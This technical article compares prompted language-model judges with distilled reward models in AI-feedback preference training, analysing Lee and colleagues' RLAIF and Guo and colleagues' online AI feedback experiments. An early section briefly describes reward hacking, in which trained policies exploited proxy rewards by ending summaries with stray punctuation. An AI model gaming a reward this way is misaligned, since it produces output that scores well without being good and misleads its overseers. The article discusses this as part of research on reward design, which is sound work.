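# Prompted language model judges versus distilled reward models: what the head-to-head experiments found

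## Two ways to turn a language model's judgement into a reward

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model so that its responses fit what people prefer. Before this stage, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses to example requests. The resulting model, called the SFT baseline, is the starting point for preference training, which uses a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning (RL). The model in training, called the policy, writes a response, a source of reward gives the response a numerical score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

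In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on the judgements of people who compare pairs of responses. People are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried having a language model make the comparisons instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A developer can prompt that language model during training to judge each response the policy writes, which makes it a prompted judge. Alternatively, the developer can collect the language model's judgements first, train a separate and usually smaller model to reproduce them, and use this distilled reward model to score the policy's responses. The two methods also differ in many other ways, which makes the experiments harder to interpret than their headline numbers suggest.

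### The reward and the penalty

Both kinds of reward are proxies for what developers want, which is good responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes trained reward models and language model judges as "proxy rewards", along with rule-based checks such as matching a maths answer to a key. A policy optimised hard enough against a proxy can find responses that score well but aren't good. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the Google study that introduced the direct method, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces. They suspected this kind of reward hacking and removed the extra symbols before human raters saw the text.

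The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the SFT baseline. Lee and colleagues maximise the average, over the policy's own responses, of

(1 − β) · r − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT baseline)

Here r is the reward, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the baseline's. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. When the reward comes from a trained model, the penalty also keeps the policy close to the sort of response that the reward model saw in training, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

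### The distilled pipeline

The starting data is a stored set of pairs, each made of one input and two responses to it. For summarization, Lee and colleagues used about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI researchers had collected for an earlier study. They gave each pair to PaLM 2 Large, a Google model not trained for this task, in a prompt containing instructions, the post, both summaries and the closing words "Preferred Summary=". With the prompt that worked best for summaries, the model first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers added to the prompt before asking for a verdict.

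Lee and colleagues expressed each verdict as a pair of probabilities. They took the model's probabilities of producing "1" and "2" as its next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescaled them to sum to one. Because judges tend to favour the response in a certain position, the researchers asked twice, swapping the order, and averaged the results. If summary A gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the stored label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

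The reward model takes one response and outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that response A beats response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9, the gap is 0.4 and the predicted probability that A beats B is σ(0.4), or about 60%. Only the gap affects this prediction, so adding 5 to both scores would not change it.

Training fits the numbers to the labels by minimising

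−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which comes to 0.51 in the example if A was the preferred summary, and to 0.91 if the label went to B. That is the version for yes-or-no labels. For a soft label p, the loss is −[p · log σ(g) + (1 − p) · log σ(−g)], with g for the gap. With p = 0.6 it reaches its minimum at g = log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. So a judge that is 60% sure teaches the reward model to be 60% sure, whereas a hard label on the same pair would keep pushing the gap upwards.

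The reward model then stays fixed during RL. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and the RL algorithm uses that score to update the policy. The judge has no further part in training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the policy and the reward model were both PaLM 2 Extra-Small, much smaller than the judge that wrote the labels.

### The direct pipeline

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) drops the stored pairs and the reward model. Each time the policy writes a response, the training software puts it to the judge with a short prompt asking for a score from 1 (awful, in the summarization prompt) to 10 (perfect). Here too Lee and colleagues used the probabilities behind the answer. They took the probability of each score token, rescaled these to sum to one, and computed the weighted average

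s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives probability 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, then s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. This score is then rescaled from the 1-to-10 range to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is 2 × (7.1 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.36.

Averaging over the probabilities can separate responses that have the same most likely score. Suppose a second response has probabilities of 0.3 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.2 on an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both responses, but the first averages 7.1 and the second 6.9, so the policy still gets a signal about which one was better. Coarse scores lose that signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example in which eight responses to one prompt receive rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs (53.6%) are ties.

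The two kinds of reward also differ in scale, which changes the effect of the penalty. One point on the judge's ten-point scale is worth 0.22 after rescaling, while a reward model that is only 60% sure one response is better than another scores them 0.4 apart. With the same β of 0.05, that weak preference offsets the penalty for nearly twice as much drift from the SFT baseline as a full point from the judge.

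A prompted judge can also be used during training without RL. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, online AI feedback (OAIF), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each training step, the judge compares two new responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) updates the policy directly from the preferred and rejected ones.

### What else changes

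The two methods differ in ways besides whether the reward is direct or distilled. The table lists these differences, using details from Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments where the general description doesn't specify them.

| | Distilled reward model | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge works | Once, before RL | At every training step |
| Whose responses it judges | Stored ones, often from other models | The current policy's |
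| Judge size (Lee and colleagues) | PaLM 2 Large; Extra-Small in one run | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
| Format (Lee and colleagues) | Two responses, both orders, written reasoning first | One response, score from 1 to 10, short prompt |
| Cost of a larger judge | Paid once | Paid at every step |

As the row on format shows, the direct and distilled runs used different prompts even when judge size matched. Lee and colleagues ran the distilled pipeline with an Extra-Small judge to match the direct run, and they describe the two runs as differing only in the reward function, which includes the judge's prompt. The stored labels came from a detailed pairwise prompt with written reasoning, and the direct scores came from a short pointwise one. A gap between the two policies could therefore come from the prompt as well as from the distillation.

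Guo and colleagues separate two mismatches between the responses the judge sees and those the policy writes. The first exists before training starts, if the stored responses came from another model. The second grows as training changes the policy. Lee and colleagues' summarization runs had both, since the stored summaries dated from 2020 and the policy was a PaLM 2 model from 2023. To check how large the first mismatch can be, Guo and colleagues computed the probability of different summaries under an older model, GPT-2 Large, and found that it gave clearly lower probability to summaries from PaLM 2 Small than to its own.

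The distilled pipeline should be cheaper, though how much cheaper depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair with GPT-4 cost about $0.06 at 2023 prices, covering both orders and the reasoning, against $0.67 for a human label. At $0.06 a pair, labelling 92,000 pairs is a one-time cost of roughly $5,500. Their RL settings, eight passes over some 117,000 training posts, imply more than 900,000 responses to score, whether a judge or a reward model scores them. If the two models are the same size and the judge's verdict is a single token, the pipelines cost about the same per step, apart from the judge's longer prompt.

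A large judge can add substantially to the time and compute that training takes. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a run with a 117-billion-parameter judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, while the run without it took 8.8 hours on four. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts with a small classifier that read the internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter judge took 25 hours of judging time and the classifier took 2.3, a 10.7-fold difference. The whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the larger judge, because the judge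 calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time either way.

### Win rate, labeler agreement and a fair comparison

Finished policies are usually compared by win rate, which is how often an evaluator prefers policy A's response to policy B's on the same input. A win rate of 50% means no preference. Win rates from Lee and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues had people rank the responses without ties, three raters to each case, while Guo and colleagues' raters scored responses from 1 to 5 and could end in a tie. Win rates also depend on the choice of policy B. Many papers report only the win rate over the SFT baseline, which can suggest a small difference between two policies that evaluators can't tell apart in a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues' policies trained with AI and human feedback beat the baseline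 on summaries 71% and 73% of the time, respectively, but each won half the time against the other.

Labeler agreement measures the judge itself, before any policy is trained. It is the share of response pairs on which the judge prefers the response that humans preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. A soft label of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.99, because only which response the judge prefers matters. With the best prompt, PaLM 2 Large reached 78.0% on summaries, a task where people agree with one another 73–77% of the time.

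A clean head-to-head between a prompted judge and a distilled reward model would hold these things equal:

- the starting policy, the prompts it trains on, the training algorithm and the number of updates;
- the judge, meaning the same model at the same size for the stored labels and for the live scores;
- the question put to the judge, including the wording, pairwise or pointwise format, and whether written reasoning comes first;
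- the strength of the drift penalty, after allowing for the scale of each reward;
- the rule for choosing the final checkpoint (Lee and colleagues took four high-reward candidates per policy, then used an automatic judge and their own reading of a dozen examples);
- the evaluator, preferably people, and otherwise a model that had no part in the training;
- response length, or a correction for it, since raters tend to favour longer responses.

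Compute is hard to match because, with a large judge, experimenters cannot equalise both the number of updates and the total compute. They have to match one and report the other. Xie and colleagues come close to a matched design on most other factors. They keep the policy, optimizer, schedule, response budget and final evaluator fixed and change only the reward. But changing the reward also changes the size of the judging model, how it delivers a verdict and where the labels come from, since the small classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts while the 8-billion-parameter judge relied on its own.

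### Why direct scoring might do better

Lee and colleagues give two reasons to expect the direct method to do better. The first is that distillation introduces errors, because the reward model is a copy of the judge made from a finite set of labels, and the policy learns from the copy's mistakes. This assumes the copy is worse than the original. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes a method for rating websites, argues that with enough data from the right domain, a reward model trained to predict human preferences can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run. Such a model is more than a copy, though, if its labels come from a better source than the judge.

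The other reason is staleness, meaning that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those the model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues show this in a toy problem where the policy outputs a two-dimensional action instead of text. The reward model is accurate at first, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward rises for a while and then falls. They also prove that collecting more labels on the old responses does not generally fix this, because the parameters that best fit the SFT baseline's responses are not those that best fit a later policy's. The proof applies only if the reward model cannot match the true preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption for small reward models but less safe as they grow.

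A prompted judge has no small set of training pairs for the policy to drift away from, but it is still a fixed model, and the policy can start producing responses that it over-scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked for this by logging the true correctness of all 25,600 responses in each training run. The average reward from its calibrated judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so over-scoring did not set in. However, each run lasted 100 steps and used questions with an answer key.

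## Direct RLAIF against a distilled reward model in summarization and dialogue

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google preprint, compared summarization policies trained with each kind of reward by asking people which summaries they preferred. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with direct RLAIF, but it's harder to say why because the two training setups differed in more than the reward. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 added a result on helpful dialogue, but it is too limited to help much.

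### Training and rating

The policy, the reward model and the judge in the main comparison were different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS). Lee and colleagues made the SFT baseline by training PaLM 2 XS for one pass over Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries. The judge was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, which Google had trained to follow requests in general but not to summarize Reddit posts or rate the summaries. To make the reward model, they trained a copy of the SFT baseline on the judge's labels.

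Both policies learned through REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm that dates from 1992. The policy writes a whole summary of up to 128 tokens and gets one reward, after the last token. A second network, the value model, predicts that reward from the text so far. For each token, training then minimises

−log π(token | text so far) · (R − V)

where π is the probability the policy gave the token, R is the reward for the finished summary and V is the value model's prediction. A summary that beats the prediction becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely even if its reward was positive. With a reward of 0.36 and a prediction of 0.5, for example, the policy becomes less likely to write that summary again.

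So the two kinds of reward don't need the same zero point. If every reward were 5 higher, the value model would learn to predict 5 more, and the difference between reward and prediction would stay the same.

Lee and colleagues collected human ratings for about 2,000 items across all their experiments, with three raters ranking three responses to each item. They measured agreement between raters with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was between 0.6 and 0.7, which Lee and colleagues call reasonable.

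### The result on summaries

Raters preferred the direct policy's summaries to the SFT baseline's 74% of the time. The distilled policy, whose reward model had learned from the same XS judge, beat the baseline 68% of the time. When raters compared the two policies, they chose the direct one 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues found both gaps statistically significant and reached similar conclusions after adjusting for response length.

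The table adds the runs in which the much larger PaLM 2 Large (L) wrote the labels for the reward model.

| Task | Policy A | Policy B | How often raters preferred A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Direct, XS judge | SFT baseline | 74% |
| Summaries | Distilled, XS judge | SFT baseline | 68% |
| Summaries | Direct, XS judge | Distilled, XS judge | 60% |
| Summaries | Distilled, L judge | SFT baseline | 71% |
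| Summaries | Direct, XS judge | Distilled, L judge | No direct test |
| Helpful dialogue | Direct, XS judge | SFT baseline | 66% |
| Helpful dialogue | Distilled, L judge | SFT baseline | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue | Direct, XS judge | Distilled, L judge | No direct test |

Raters compared a direct policy with a distilled one only once, on summaries, and both policies were trained with the small judge. Every other comparison between the two methods is indirect, based on how each did against the SFT baseline.

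The three win rates from the XS runs are reasonably consistent. If raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 74% for the direct policy and 68% for the distilled one against a common baseline would imply that the direct policy beats the distilled one about 57% of the time, compared with the 60% observed.

Lee and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the gap between 71% and 68%, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. They don't state how many comparisons each win rate is based on, but a three-point gap has that p-value with about 1,500 comparisons per win rate. Since there were only 2,000 items in total, that probably means around 500 items, with each of the three raters counted separately. Three rankings of the same summaries aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the test assumes.

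In the worst case, where the three raters always agree, there are only 500 data points. The gap between 74% and 68% is then about two standard errors, which is borderline. The raters' 60% preference for the direct policy's summaries is still about four and a half standard errors from an even split, so it looks real.

It is less clear whether another pair of training runs would give the same result, since Lee and colleagues describe one policy per arm. Their other experiments give some idea of how much a win rate can move when the recipe stays the same. The policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main comparison, while a policy trained with the same judge and prompt in a separate experiment on prompts beat it 67% of the time. That four-point difference is two-thirds of the six-point gap between the direct and distilled policies. The policy trained on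 human feedback got 73% in one session and 74% in another. The 60% head-to-head result doesn't depend on comparing sessions, but it does depend on the two particular policies that the raters saw.

Raters never compared the policy trained directly with a small judge (74%) against the policies trained with a distilled large judge (71%) or human feedback (73%). The differences between these percentages are also smaller than the swings above, so they don't establish that using a small judge directly is as good as either alternative.

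### The result on dialogue

For dialogue, Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness data, which has more than 40,000 training examples. Each example contains a conversation with an AI assistant, two possible replies, and a human's choice of the more helpful and honest one. The SFT baseline was the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, with no extra fine-tuning for this task.

The 2023 preprint did not test direct RLAIF on dialogue. In a footnote to the slides for their 2024 talk, Lee and colleagues say that the direct policy beat the baseline 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the usual distilled version. On its face, this is more impressive than the summarization result, because the direct policy relied on the XS judge, which should have been a handicap against a distilled version with labels from PaLM 2 Large.

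But the gap is only three points, and nobody compared the two policies' replies directly. By the same Bradley-Terry arithmetic, 66% and 63% would imply that the direct policy wins about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. That arithmetic was off by about three points for the direct and distilled policies on summaries, and by about as much in both tasks when Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with human feedback. An error that size would be enough to erase the direct policy's lead.

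The statistical evidence for a gap is also weak. If each win rate again rests on about 1,500 comparisons, the p-value is roughly 0.08, and it would be higher after allowing for the overlap between raters. The 2023 preprint included the 63% but not the 66%, so the ratings probably come from different sessions. The safest reading is that the direct policy with a small judge did about as well as the distilled policy with a large one. That would still be useful, because a developer could do without the large judge. However, crediting the direct method for this would require a distilled dialogue policy with the XS judge, which the results don't include.

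In the direct dialogue run, the judge and the starting policy were both instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS models. In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues say that RLAIF can beat the baseline even when the judge is "the exact same checkpoint as the initial policy", and this run seems to fit that description. If so, a model got better at helpful dialogue by training on its own scores of its own replies, and the wording of the prompt was the only outside source of judgement.

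The two versions of the paper give consistent summarization figures, but the 2024 version states the results more broadly. In 2023, Lee and colleagues wrote that directly prompting the judge "can outperform" the distilled setup, and described this as one experiment on summaries. In 2024, they wrote that the direct method "achieves superior performance to canonical RLAIF", without naming a task. The summarization result supports that claim for a small judge, but the dialogue result adds little support.

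### More than the reward function

Lee and colleagues describe the two arms as differing only in the reward, but the judge's prompts differed in more than length and format. The prompt for the stored labels defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The prompt for the direct scores had a single sentence of instructions to rate "the quality of the SUMMARY" and defined only the ends of the scale. Lee and colleagues' general description of the direct method mentions a prompt that lists dimensions such as factuality and coherence, but the summarization prompt in their appendix lists none.

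The longer prompt may not have given the distilled policy an advantage. Definitions and written reasoning slightly improved PaLM 2 Large's agreement with humans on summaries, but a model as small as XS may not benefit in the same way. A judge can also make a mistake in its written reasoning and base its verdict on it. In one of the paper's examples, the judge marked down a summary for claiming that the author's girlfriend had graduated from college, which the summary didn't claim.

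Position bias is a more specific problem for the distilled policy. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the XS judge chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, almost always the second. Averaging over both orders is meant to cancel this bias, but it leaves a weak label. Suppose the judge gives summary B a probability of 0.8 when B comes second, and gives summary A 0.7 when A comes second. A's probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.7, which average to 0.45, so the stored label favours B by 0.55 to 0.45. That preference reflects only the judge's slightly greater confidence when B came second.

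The direct policy avoided this because its judge scored one summary at a time. A distilled reward model could also have this advantage of pointwise scoring. Lee and colleagues could have trained theirs on the XS judge's scores for single summaries, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the scoring format.

The judge also evaluated different text in the two arms. It labelled older models' summaries to train the reward model, and directly scored the current policy's summaries. Some of this difference is unavoidable, but the judge could have labelled pairs of summaries from Lee and colleagues' own SFT baseline. The reward model would then at least have started training on the kind of text it had to score.

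One difference gives the distilled policy a small advantage. Its reward model started from the SFT baseline, so it had been trained on more than 100,000 posts with human-written summaries, and the judge hadn't. With PaLM 2 Large's labels, a reward model that started this way agreed with humans on 74.2% of pairs, compared with 73.0% for one that started from the plain PaLM 2 XS.

The last difference is the scale of the rewards. What follows is an inference from the paper's formulas, not something that Lee and colleagues tested. For the objective they used, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

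(SFT baseline's probability) × exp(r · (1 − β)/β)

With β at 0.05, the multiplier on r is 19. Under the ideal policy, one extra point on the judge's ten-point scale, worth 0.22 after rescaling, would make a response almost 70 times more likely relative to the baseline. A reward model that has learned a label of 0.55 scores two summaries 0.20 apart, which gives a factor of about 45. At a label of 0.6, the gap is 0.41 and the factor is about 2,200. No real training run gets close to the ideal policy, but the calculation shows how strongly the spread of the rewards affects how far the policy is pushed from the baseline.

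If position bias pushed many of the XS judge's labels towards 0.5, the reward model's scores would have been close together, and the same β would have restrained the distilled policy more. Some of the 68% might then come from the distilled policy staying too close to the baseline, which a lower β could have fixed. But small models often give similar scores to everything, and if the XS judge gave nearly every summary a 7 or an 8, the direct policy would have had the weaker signal. Running each arm at several values of β and comparing the best policy from each would settle this.

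### Did distillation lose information?

In Lee and colleagues' paper, the reward model agreed with humans on 66.4% of pairs, while the XS judge that labelled its training data agreed on 62.7%. One would expect the reverse if distillation introduced errors, as they suggest.

The judge's score and the reward model's score come from different test sets. Lee and colleagues tested the judge on a sample of the training pairs, keeping only those where the human rater had been confident of the choice. They tested the reward model on held-out pairs and don't mention a confidence filter there. If there was no filter, the reward model did better on a harder test, so its true lead over the judge would be larger than 3.7 points. There is some reason to suspect a filter, because the reward model trained on human labels scored 79.3% on the held-out pairs, above the 73–77% rate at which people agree with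 one another on this dataset. If both test sets were filtered, the comparison is roughly fair. In either case, the reward model seems unlikely to have been worse than the judge on stored summaries.

A distilled reward model can be better than the judge that labeled its training data because training can average out noise in the labels. The XS judge's labels were full of noise from position bias. The reward model scores one summary at a time and cannot represent position, so much of that noise should average out over some 92,000 pairs, leaving the part of the signal that depends on the text. The reward model's head start on Reddit summaries would also have helped.

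Distillation can lose more information when the judge is better. PaLM 2 Large agreed with humans on 78.0% of the filtered pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels reached 74.2%, although a simpler prompt for the same judge produced a reward model that reached 77.9%. Lee and colleagues ran the direct method only with the XS judge, so if distillation does lose information, they tested the direct method where avoiding that loss would help least.

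This doesn't rule out the explanation, because agreement on stored pairs is a crude measure. It depends only on which summary gets the higher score, while the policy's training also depends on the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is, since the simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model but a worse policy.

The judge's 62.7% agreement with humans was measured using the pairwise prompt with written reasoning, but the direct policy never trained on verdicts from that prompt. The corresponding figure for scoring single summaries is missing, and it could be much higher or lower. It would be easy to measure by running the direct prompt on the held-out pairs and counting how often the summary that humans preferred got the higher score. If the result were, say, 72%, it would be enough to explain the direct policy's lead.

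### The case for staleness

Lee and colleagues' other explanation, staleness, appears only in the 2024 version of the paper, and they did not run an experiment that could test it. They would have needed a third policy, trained with a reward model that was itself retrained during RL on the judge's labels for the policy's latest summaries. If this policy had matched the direct one, staleness would be the likely cause of the gap, and if it had performed like the distilled policy, the cause would be something else, such as the prompt. In 2023, Lee and colleagues listed a related idea, repeating the whole process with new pairs from the most recent policy, among their open questions.

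Their results do contain some indirect evidence. Three of their summarization policies trained against a fixed reward model, all on the same stored pairs but with labels from different sources:

| Source of labels | Reward model's agreement with humans | Policy's win rate against SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| XS judge | 66.4% | 68% |
| L judge | 74.2% | 71% |
| Humans | 79.3% | 73% |

The three reward models differed by 13 points in accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed by only five points in win rate. Better labels seem to have helped a little. All three policies may have been limited because their reward models learned from summaries by older models and were not updated during training. The direct policy had a 74% win rate, slightly above all three, even though the XS judge was the weakest source of labels on the pairwise test.

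Two main explanations remain. The XS judge may be much better at scoring single summaries than its 62.7% accuracy on pairs suggests, in which case the prompt and the format explain most of the direct policy's lead. Or accuracy on stored summaries may be a poor measure of how well a reward model guides a policy whose summaries have since changed, in which case the lead comes from judging fresh text. Lee and colleagues' data fit both explanations. If the first is right, a developer can keep the cheaper distilled pipeline and change the prompt. If the second is right, a better prompt won't help for long, and the developer has to keep collecting judgements while the policy trains.

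## Online AI feedback against a fixed reward model

Lee and colleagues could not tell whether their direct policy won because its judge saw fresh text or because its judge got a different prompt. An experiment by Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to an answer. They trained policies with online AI feedback (OAIF), and in one run they replaced the prompted judge with a fixed reward model without changing the training algorithm. The policy trained with the judge won easily, but the judge had several advantages besides fresh text, and the only evaluator comparing the two policies was another language model.

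### The training loop

OAIF needs an SFT baseline, a list of prompts and a judge, but no stored responses. At each step, the policy samples two responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they usually differ. The judge compares them in both orders, and Guo and colleagues average the two verdicts, as Lee and colleagues did when labelling stored pairs. The response with the higher average counts as preferred. The policy is then updated using a loss function, and the updated policy generates the next pair.

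Guo and colleagues tried three loss functions: DPO, identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on one quantity,

L = log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

where π is the current policy's probability of writing a response and π₀ is the SFT baseline's. L is zero at the start and grows as the policy shifts towards preferred responses and away from rejected ones. The losses are

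- DPO: −log σ(βL), with β = 0.1
- IPO: (L − 1/(2β))², with β = 1
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βL), with β = 0.002

DPO's loss falls from 0.69 at L = 0 to 0.31 at L = 10, and its push on the policy weakens as L grows. IPO's loss is lowest at L = 0.5, so it pushes L back down if L goes higher. SLiC's push stops only when L reaches 500, which is so high that the push is effectively constant.

The losses at this stage depend only on which response won, not on the judge's confidence, so a verdict at 51% confidence moves the policy as much as one at 99%. Lee and colleagues instead trained their reward model on the judge's probabilities.

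Online AI feedback needs many calls to the judge. Each step covers 128 prompts and requires 256 calls. Guo and colleagues saw changes in a policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs, and their training curves on summaries run to about 12,000 steps, or 1.5 million pairs. The stored summarization dataset that Lee and colleagues used has about 92,000 pairs.

### The four-way human test

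In the main comparison, the policy was PaLM 2 XS and the judge was PaLM 2 L. Guo and colleagues trained three other policies from the same starting point on Reddit TL;DR. They trained one with offline DPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs with human labels. They trained the other two with RLHF and RLAIF, using fixed reward models and Lee and colleagues' training procedures. PaLM 2 L also supplied the labels for RLAIF, so both AI-feedback policies relied on the same judge.

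The average score from three raters decided which policy had done best on each post.

| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Online DPO (OAIF) preferred | 58% |
| Offline DPO preferred | 7% |
| RLHF preferred | 6% |
| RLAIF preferred | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

Guo and colleagues don't state how many posts the raters saw, but it was probably 100. For online DPO against offline DPO on this task, they report 63.74% wins, 28.57% ties and 7.69% losses. These percentages match 58, 26 and 7 posts out of 91, which are the four-way counts for 100 posts after removing the nine on which RLHF or RLAIF came first. The two results therefore probably come from a single set of ratings.

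With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 58% is about ten points. Online DPO still ranks above the rest, but the sample is too small to distinguish RLAIF's 3% from RLHF's 6%. The format also makes weaker policies look worse than pairwise comparisons would, because a policy scores only when it beats all three others at once.

The large gap between online DPO and RLAIF doesn't isolate the effect of using a judge instead of a reward model, because the training methods also differed. RLAIF trained its policy by reinforcement learning, with a value model to predict rewards and a separate penalty for drift. OAIF trained its policy with DPO, which needs no value model and builds the SFT baseline into its loss. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, regardless of where the preferences came from.

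Guo and colleagues draw two different lessons from the comparison. In their conclusion, they write that the two methods get feedback of the same quality, so "only the learning procedures differ". That would make the result evidence about DPO and reinforcement learning. This reading also counts the reward model as part of the learning procedure, although PaLM 2 L never gives feedback on the RLAIF policy's own outputs. Elsewhere, they credit the result to the prompted judge, based on one further experiment.

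### Same algorithm, different source of preferences

For this experiment, Guo and colleagues took the reward model from the RLAIF run and used it in the OAIF loop. At each step the policy wrote two responses, the reward model scored both, and DPO updated the policy towards the one with the higher score. This gives three policies, each one change away from the next:

| Policy | Algorithm | Source of preferences during training |
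|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Reinforcement learning | Fixed reward model |
| Online DPO with a reward model | DPO | The same fixed reward model |
| Online DPO with a judge (OAIF) | DPO | Prompted PaLM 2 L |

The middle policy beat RLAIF, but Guo and colleagues don't report the margin. It won less than 30% of the time against the OAIF policy. Gemini Pro, another Google model, judged these comparisons, and human raters did not evaluate the middle policy.

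So the algorithm and the source of preferences each explain some of the gap between OAIF and RLAIF. Gemini Pro preferred the OAIF policy to the RLAIF policy 82% of the time. If its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the OAIF policy beat the middle one at least 70% of the time, then the middle policy beat RLAIF at most about 67% of the time. By this rough calculation, replacing the reward model with the judge accounts for at least 55% of the total gap on the log-odds scale, where Bradley-Terry gaps add up.

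This is the best evidence in the paper for prompting a judge during training. But several things changed along with the source of preferences.

The most obvious difference between the judge and the reward model is size. Guo and colleagues don't give the size of their reward model, but they followed Lee and colleagues' procedures, in which it was XS. If theirs was also XS, the PaLM 2 L judge was much larger. Judge size matters a great deal in this setup, since an OAIF policy trained with an XS judge won only 41% of comparisons with RLAIF. A developer who can run a large judge at every step might reasonably count its size as an advantage of the direct method, because the distilled pipeline exists largely to avoid doing that. But an advantage due to size wouldn't show whether distillation itself does harm.

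The judge also saw both responses side by side, while the reward model scored each one alone. The judge gave a new verdict on every pair, perhaps over a million in total, while the reward model had to generalise from a stored set. The reward model would therefore have had less information than the judge even if it had never gone stale.

The evaluation may also have favored the OAIF policy. Gemini Pro compared summaries using the same written prompt that PaLM 2 L had used during training, with the same definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. A policy trained directly on that prompt has an advantage when another model judges with it, whether or not people would prefer its summaries. The OAIF policy also wrote longer summaries, which may have helped it.

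Distillation error alone probably doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues' reward model trailed PaLM 2 L by only about four points in agreement with humans. If Guo and colleagues' reward model was similar, that gap seems too small to produce a 70–30 split between policies. The split probably also reflects something that stored pairs don't measure, and Guo and colleagues favour staleness as the explanation. They could have tested this by retraining the reward model as the policy changed, but decided that doing so would "greatly complicate the training pipeline" and raise its cost.

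### Fresh responses against stored ones

Guo and colleagues also used human raters to compare policies trained with online and offline versions of the same loss. On summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64%, 59% and 60% of the time, and preferred the offline version 8%, 20% and 4% of the time. The online versions of IPO and SLiC won by similar margins on summaries. Neither the online nor the offline training used a reward model, so these results compare fresh data with stored data. The source of the labels also differed, since the offline policies learned from human preferences and the online ones from labels by PaLM 2 L.

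In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) removed that second difference. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with DPO and used one trained reward model to label both the fresh and the stored pairs. The stored pairs came from the policy's own SFT baseline, so the two versions began with no mismatch, and each got the same number of labels.

On summaries, online DPO beat human-written references 77.2% of the time, while offline DPO beat them 72.0% of the time, averaged over three training runs. Under a Bradley-Terry model, online DPO would beat offline DPO about 57% of the time. The gap was larger on harmless dialogue, at 96.9% for online DPO and 77.5% for offline DPO. The same reward model labelled the data and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each policy learned that model's preferences.

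At least for summaries, this suggests that much of the gap Guo and colleagues found comes from the source of the stored data rather than from policies drifting during training. Their offline policy learned from older models' summaries. The two studies also used different policies and evaluators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Does a fixed reward model go stale?

Several groups have since studied what happens to a fixed reward model as the policy changes. *MetaRM* (2024) sampled two policy responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different points in training and recorded the gap between their reward scores. The spread of these gaps shrank as training went on, which the paper attributes to the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. The responses may instead have become more alike, since reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, and a good reward model would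 then show the same trend.

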